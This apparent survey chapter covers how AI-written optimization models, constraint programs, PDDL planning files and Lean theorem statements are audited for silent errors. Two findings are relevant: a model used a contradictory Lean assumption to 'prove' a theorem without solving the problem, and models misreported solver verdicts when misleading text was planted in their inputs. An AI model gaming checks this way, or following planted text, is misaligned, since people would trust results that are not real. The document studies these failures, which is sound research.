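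Stronger models can also introduce errors when correcting their own work. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 7.9% of its wrong outputs but broke 6.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%. OPT-Kraken raised accuracy to 65.7% without breaking any right outputs.

Replacing the contracts with unrestricted local rewriting reduced DeepSeek's final accuracy from 64.9% to 57.8%, but raised the share of correct outputs made wrong only from 0.6% to 1.1%. It therefore seems that the contracts helped mostly by making corrections succeed, and that the final audit blocked most harmful rewrites even without the contracts.

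These scores depend on value matches, but reviewers also compared 339 selected models with their descriptions, without knowing which versions had been repaired, and reached a verdict on 330. The share judged faithful rose from 2.7% before repair to 51.8% after, so nearly half of the reviewed models were still unfaithful. The models were not selected at random, so these percentages do not describe DeepSeek's outputs in general.

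### A broken rule and an unchecked one

A repair system also needs a way to handle checks that find nothing. In VERAS, Ma and colleagues' system, each programmed check records which rules it covers. Suppose a check of the plant's plan to make 10 brackets adds up only machine hours. The check finds no error, but its record shows that it did not cover assembly. VERAS treats this as a gap in coverage, which needs a different response from a broken rule.

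If a check finds a broken rule, VERAS sends the author agent a repair request with the affected decisions and the size of the violation. If the check finds only gaps, VERAS sends the plan to a separate challenger agent. VERAS uses any remaining time to improve the objective.

VERAS accepts a revision only if the output is still valid and the programmed checks show no worse violations. This test protects only the rules that those checks cover. If no check covers the assembly rule and the challenger also overlooks it, a revision that replaces 2 housings and 6 brackets with 10 brackets appears to improve the objective from 780 to 900 dollars. Searching for a better objective value can therefore lead the system towards a model with a missing constraint.

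VERAS called the challenger for 103 of the 107 benchmark tasks and accepted 114 of 132 revisions meant to improve the objective. The full system passed five of the six hard tasks. Without the acceptance rule, it still produced feasible plans for five, but only two were good enough to pass. It also passed two without the step that repairs broken rules. These differences, too, are only rough indications.

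### Which flags are worth reviewing

Li and Hai propose triage that runs the sound tests first and treats the five-vote judge's verdict as advisory. Excluding doubled objectives and redundant rows, their panel contains 108 mutants, and the two methods together caught 106 of them. Both methods flagged 62, only the judge flagged 43, and only the tests flagged one.

The tests add very little recall, but they supply proofs for 63 of the judge's flags. All the false alarms are among the judge's other flags, so a reviewer can concentrate on those. For a new problem without a reference formulation, the proofs will cover fewer errors, and only the judge could flag the plant's missing assembly limit.

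Whether to review flags at all depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose reviewing a flag costs one unit and using a wrong model costs R units. Reviewing every flag then pays for itself if

```
R × (number of true flags) > number of all flags
```

Li and Hai applied this to the 5,769 formulations from Qwen2.5-7B, running the sound tests without references. The tests raised 1,094 flags, about 778 of them on formulations with a wrong value. Reviewing all the flagged formulations is worthwhile if a wrong model costs more than 1.41 times as much as a review. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1.19 for the DeepSeek judge, excluding the cost of running it. The judge also caught almost five times as many wrong formulations as the tests did.

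These thresholds are low because two thirds of the formulations were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong and the auditors' rates stayed the same, the threshold would be about 8 for the tests and 4 for the judge. A faulty production plan that a plant follows for months could easily cost more than eight reviews. For a small, one-off decision, the reviews might not be worth it.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right and that correcting the model requires no extra work. It counts every flag on a formulation that gives the right value as wasted, although about 23% of such flags on NL4OPT pointed to a faulty formulation.

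### How people review models

Most of the evidence on human review comes from teams that built benchmarks. For *FrontierOR*, 15 PhD researchers spent three weeks auditing 180 tasks, about 12 each. They compared each task's description, formulation, solver code and feasibility checker with the original research paper. If they worked full time, each task took a little more than one working day.

The team also ran each checker automatically on the solver's answers, which exposed mismatches between the checker and the code. They found missing constraints, unauthorised simplifications, ambiguous descriptions and checkers that tested too little or nothing. On average, a task needed two to three rounds of repair and review before it passed. This suggests a single review of a large model is often not enough.

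People can also share the review with a language model. Li and Hai first had a language model read all 155 flagged NL4OPT formulations that had the right value. People then checked every case the model labeled as a real violation or as uncertain, and a random sample of the rest. This saves time, but if the model confidently labels a real error as a false alarm, a person will see it only if it falls in the sample.

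For the benchmark in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li and colleagues had at least two of five experts review each task and submit their assessments before comparing them. One reviewer saw the reference formulations, the code and the test results. The other began with only the problem statement and the data format, and checked whether the task made sense without the intended solution. Someone reading the plant's description this way might ask how many assembly benches it has, a question that a reviewer who had already seen x + y ≤ 8 could easily miss by assuming there was one.

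## The same errors in constraint programs, planning models and theorem statements

Language models also write constraint programs, planning models and theorem statements. In each case, a tool checks part of the work but doesn't compare it with the description. Silent semantic errors therefore occur in all three, though the tools miss different kinds of error.

### Constraint programs

A constraint program lists variables, the values each may take, and the rules those values must obey. A solver searches for values that obey every rule. Typical uses include timetables and puzzles such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Some of these problems have an objective, but for many, any solution is enough.

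When a problem accepts any valid solution, a faulty program can return a correct one by chance, which hides the error. Suppose the plant wants a plan in whole units that earns at least 750 dollars. Two plans qualify, 1 housing with 7 brackets and 2 housings with 6 brackets. If the program omits the assembly limit, it also accepts three plans that the plant cannot carry out. The solver may return any of the five, including the two correct ones.

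Such a problem has no optimal value to compare, so a benchmark can instead insert the returned solution into a reference program and have a solver check whether the rules still hold. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 problems with 4,577 sets of data. Three language models wrote three kinds of program: Python code with its own search method, Python code that calls the constraint solver CP-SAT, and models in MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, also solved with CP-SAT. The table shows results for two of the language models. "Returned" means the program produced a solution in the required format within 256 seconds.

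| Kind of program | GPT-5.3-Codex: returned | Correct | DeepSeek-V3.2: returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 29.1% |
| Python with CP-SAT | 78.6% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.9% |
| MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 56.5% | 52.2% | 33.8% | 30.0% |

A solution from CP-SAT at least obeys the rules that the language model wrote down, which a hand-written search does not guarantee. On a square-packing problem, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that stopped searching on large cases and returned every square in the same corner. Answers from MiniZinc programs were wrong least often, but those programs also returned the fewest answers.

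#### Four causes of wrong programs

In 837 cases, a Python program using CP-SAT returned a solution that the reference program rejected. Wang and colleagues audited 750 of them by hand and traced them to four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a familiar problem instead of reading this one | 16% | A buyer must visit every city, although the description lets the buyer skip some |
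| Dropping a rule from a long description | 38% | The program contains seven of nine stated rules |
| Guessing the output convention | 36% | In a kidney exchange, an unmatched pair points to itself, which the reference forbids |
| Misreading a special value in the data | 10% | A fuel cost of 0 becomes "no road" when it means a free move |

The audit assigned nearly every problem a single main mechanism, so these shares describe twelve problems more than 750 separate mistakes. The third row may also include faithful programs. If the description doesn't specify how to record an unmatched pair, a program that uses another convention does not misrepresent the exchange.

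The first row also needs care, because a rule that the buyer must visit every city should make the trip expensive but still legal, so the reference should not reject it. Wang and colleagues attribute half of the failures on that problem to a second fault, a missing link between the route and the purchases.

All three language models made errors on five of the twelve problems. On one of these, Coin Grid, each model failed on exactly 25 sets of data. In the buyer's problem, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek independently added the same rule about visiting every city. Such correlated errors limit what a second language model can catch as an auditor.

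The programs went through up to four rounds of refinement, with feedback on whether they ran, used the right format and finished a harder case in time. A program that encodes only seven of a problem's nine rules can pass all of these checks, and CP-SAT's "optimal" status does not indicate that two are missing. Refinement raised the accuracy of the CP-SAT programs from 43.5% to 47.1%, mainly by repairing crashes and format errors.

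Asking for faster code could introduce new errors. It reduced the share of returned solutions that were correct from 83.9% to 67.8% for DeepSeek's CP-SAT programs. This was partly because DeepSeek added tight bounds on variables without establishing that they were valid. For the other two language models, the share changed by less than one percentage point.

#### Checkers written from the description

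When a formal model omits a rule, its solution can break that rule. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) has language-model agents write Python checkers from the description alone, before they see any MiniZinc program. Like NEMO's simulator, a checker tests a proposed solution instead of the formal model.

The system writes three candidate programs and three checkers. If most of the checkers reject a candidate's solution, the agent that wrote the candidate reads the checkers' code and decides whether to revise its program or dismiss the rejection. Three other agents then compare the candidates and the checker results, and vote on which program to keep.

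The right to dismiss a complaint matters because the checkers are often wrong. When Song and Cohen tested them using five language models, the checkers rejected between 15% and 26% of correct reference solutions. When the same language models instead read the reference programs and wrote critiques, they rejected between 28% and 73%. Testing one solution is evidently easier than judging a whole program. The experiment measured only false alarms, not how many wrong solutions the checkers would catch.

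Removing parts of the system shows how the checkers help. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, vote on the solution | 78.0% | 64.3% |
| With checkers | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| With selection agents | 78.7% | 65.0% |
| With both | 82.3% | 67.0% |

Checkers alone did not improve accuracy, because some correct programs were changed to satisfy faulty checks. The checkers helped once another agent could weigh their results against the programs, but the gain was only three or four problems. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.3% with CP-Bench, an earlier system that relies on critiques, and 78.0% with CP-SynC. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose less, from 84.3% to 86.3%.

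### Planning models

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Many planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The domain file describes the possible actions, with the conditions each one needs and the changes it makes. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A validator can then confirm that every action in the resulting plan is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

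Suppose a robot at the plant must take a housing to the paint shop and a bracket to the packing area. If the problem file omits the bracket from the goal, the planner returns a shorter plan. The validator reads the same faulty file, so it approves the plan.

On Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024, more than 96% of the files early language models generated were syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026).

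The strongest recent models have almost closed that gap. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models a correct domain file and about 60 Planetarium descriptions. Each prompt included one worked example, and the models could repair their files twice.

| Language model | Valid plan found | Same meaning as the reference |
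|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Much of the benchmark's wording is close to the structure of the problem file, which makes the translation easier. Real users write less formally. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. These figures cover only the goals, and a problem file also needs the right objects and initial state.

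PDDL 2.1 adds numbers, durations and a quantity to optimize. On 60 such problems, the system of Rosa and colleagues accepted 93% to 100% of the files from the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. This comparison allows different object names but otherwise requires the same facts, goal and objective. It is too strict to give an error rate. On Planetarium, without a worked example, it rejected almost a quarter of Opus 4.7's files, although all of them had the right meaning. Some of the PDDL 2.1 mismatches may still be serious. For instance, if a file omits the quantity to minimize, the planner can return a valid plan that is far from optimal.

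The system also used a language model as a critic. To test GPT-4.1 mini in this role, Rosa and colleagues judged 24 files by hand. The critic rejected four of the seven unfaithful files and eight of the 17 faithful ones, so its verdicts were a poor guide to whether a file was faithful. The sample is small, and a stronger critic could do better. On 60 problems about depots, logistics and satellites, repairs based partly on such verdicts lowered the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%.

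If a trusted domain file exists, a tester can compare behaviour instead of text. *SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for drones, runs plans from the generated domain in the reference domain, and reference plans in the generated domain. A plan that works only in the generated domain suggests that the domain is missing a condition, while a reference plan that fails in the generated domain suggests an invented restriction. Reference plans succeeded in the generated domains more often than generated plans succeeded in the reference domains, so the generated domains were probably too loose more often than too strict.

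### Theorem statements

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. The kernel does not check whether that statement expresses the intended claim.

Suppose a Lean theorem is meant to state that any plan within both of the plant's hour limits earns at most 780 dollars. If the theorem omits the assembly limit, it is false and cannot be proved, because 10 brackets would earn 900 dollars. If it adds the invented cap of one housing, it is true and provable but no longer covers the plan of 2 housings and 6 brackets. A failed proof can therefore expose the missing limit, which an optimization solver would not flag, but the extra cap stays hidden.

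Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous in Lean than in an optimization model. A solver would report that the model is infeasible, but in logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the theorem becomes easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but in Lean zero counts as a period of every sequence. A language model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem without solving the problem.

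Their taxonomy has four kinds of translation error:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | The problem asks for a prime with some property, but the statement accepts any number, and 1 works |
| Formalization | The terms of a sequence must strictly increase, yet the last must equal the first |
| Domain and definition | The statement allows zero where the problem requires a positive integer |
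| Lean encoding | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 |

The last kind can make a statement false even though it looks right. One problem asks when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 for t between 1 and 6. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. If t is declared as a natural number, Lean calculates 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180, so the formal statement is false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such hazards. For example, where a statement subtracts b from a, one program tries to prove that b is no larger than a, and reports the subtraction if it cannot. Others look for contradictory assumptions or try small numbers to find a counterexample. The programs reported 4,833 possible faults across 13 versions of five benchmarks, which together contain about 10,000 problems, including duplicates. They mechanically certified 398 of these faults. Half of the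 certified faults came from ProverBench, whose files declared some claims as axioms, which let a prover cite them without proof.

Errors in formal statements can raise or lower a benchmark's scores. The team corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On ProofNet, some formal statements were weaker than the problems they were meant to express, and correcting them lowered the scores. A surprisingly easy proof can reveal that a statement is too weak. For one of Paul Erdős's problems, the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

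Finding the remaining errors requires comparing the statement with the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had language models do this for 92 problems, most of them with known errors. For each problem, the auditor answered six separate questions, one per error type.

| Auditor | Recall | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 87% | 30% |
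| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 91% | 24% |
| Gemini Flash | 80% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 20% |

Even the best auditor's flags were mostly wrong, partly because the base rate is low. A problem with one error has five questions whose right answer is "no". The scoring also counts a flag as wrong if the auditor finds a real error but assigns it to the wrong type, so these figures may understate how useful the flags are to someone who only wants to know which statements to recheck. The auditors did best on wrong definitions and missing requirements, and worst on formalization errors, where they had to judge whether the logic as a whole preserved the meaning.

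### Putting the verdict into words

A language model can also misreport a correct verdict. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studied systems in which a language model translates a question into logic, a solver decides it, and a language model reports the result. A separate program can confirm the solver's verdict but not the language model's report of it.

The sentence that reports a solver's verdict can be easy to get wrong. When the solver proves that the plant can never make more than 10 brackets a day, it returns "unsatisfiable". A language model that reported this as "the plant has no feasible plan" would make a reassuring result sound alarming.

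Such mistakes were rare under neutral prompts. Huang and Deng tested five open-weight models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and only Llama 3.1 8B contradicted the solver, in 4 of 240 cases. Mistakes became common when the researchers planted misleading text in the material the model read. They did not test the leading commercial models.

The remedy is to have an ordinary program output the conclusion whenever the verdict determines it. For the plant, a program could print the numbers of housings and brackets and the profit directly from the solver's result, and leave the language model to explain them. This protects only the last step, so an error in the formulation would still reach the user.

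### Which auditors carry over

Reading is the easiest auditing method to apply to constraint programs, planning models and theorem statements, because a language model can compare a description with any formal text. It still raises false alarms, and in constraint programming the model's critiques were less reliable than checks on the solution.

Those checks work wherever the tool returns something that a program can test. For a timetable or a robot's plan, a tester can write the check from the description and ignore how the formal model works. This approach fails for proofs, because a proof can be valid and still establish the wrong claim. The closest substitute is to test the formal statement on small cases. If the original claim is true, a counterexample to the formal statement exposes a translation error.

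Comparing a model with a reference also works here, but, as in optimization, someone must already have a correct version. In planning it takes extra work, because Planetarium needs special code for each domain to compare meaning.

Tests that change the data depend most on optimization, because they check that the optimal value moves in a predictable direction. A problem where any valid solution will do has no optimal value. Some of the tests still work in a weaker form, by checking only whether a solution exists. If the plant must earn at least 750 dollars, cutting the assembly hours to zero should leave no solution, but a program that omits the assembly limit will still return one. Raising a capacity should never make a solvable problem unsolvable. The tests that rely on curvature or on a prohibitive price can't be used without an objective.

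Planning falls in between, because the length or cost of the best plan can serve as the value. For example, adding a goal can never make the shortest plan shorter. But the tester needs a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, and many planners stop at the first one they find. With theorem statements, even a yes-or-no answer is hard to get. If a tester removes an assumption that should matter and the prover fails, the new statement may be false, or the prover may have missed a proof.
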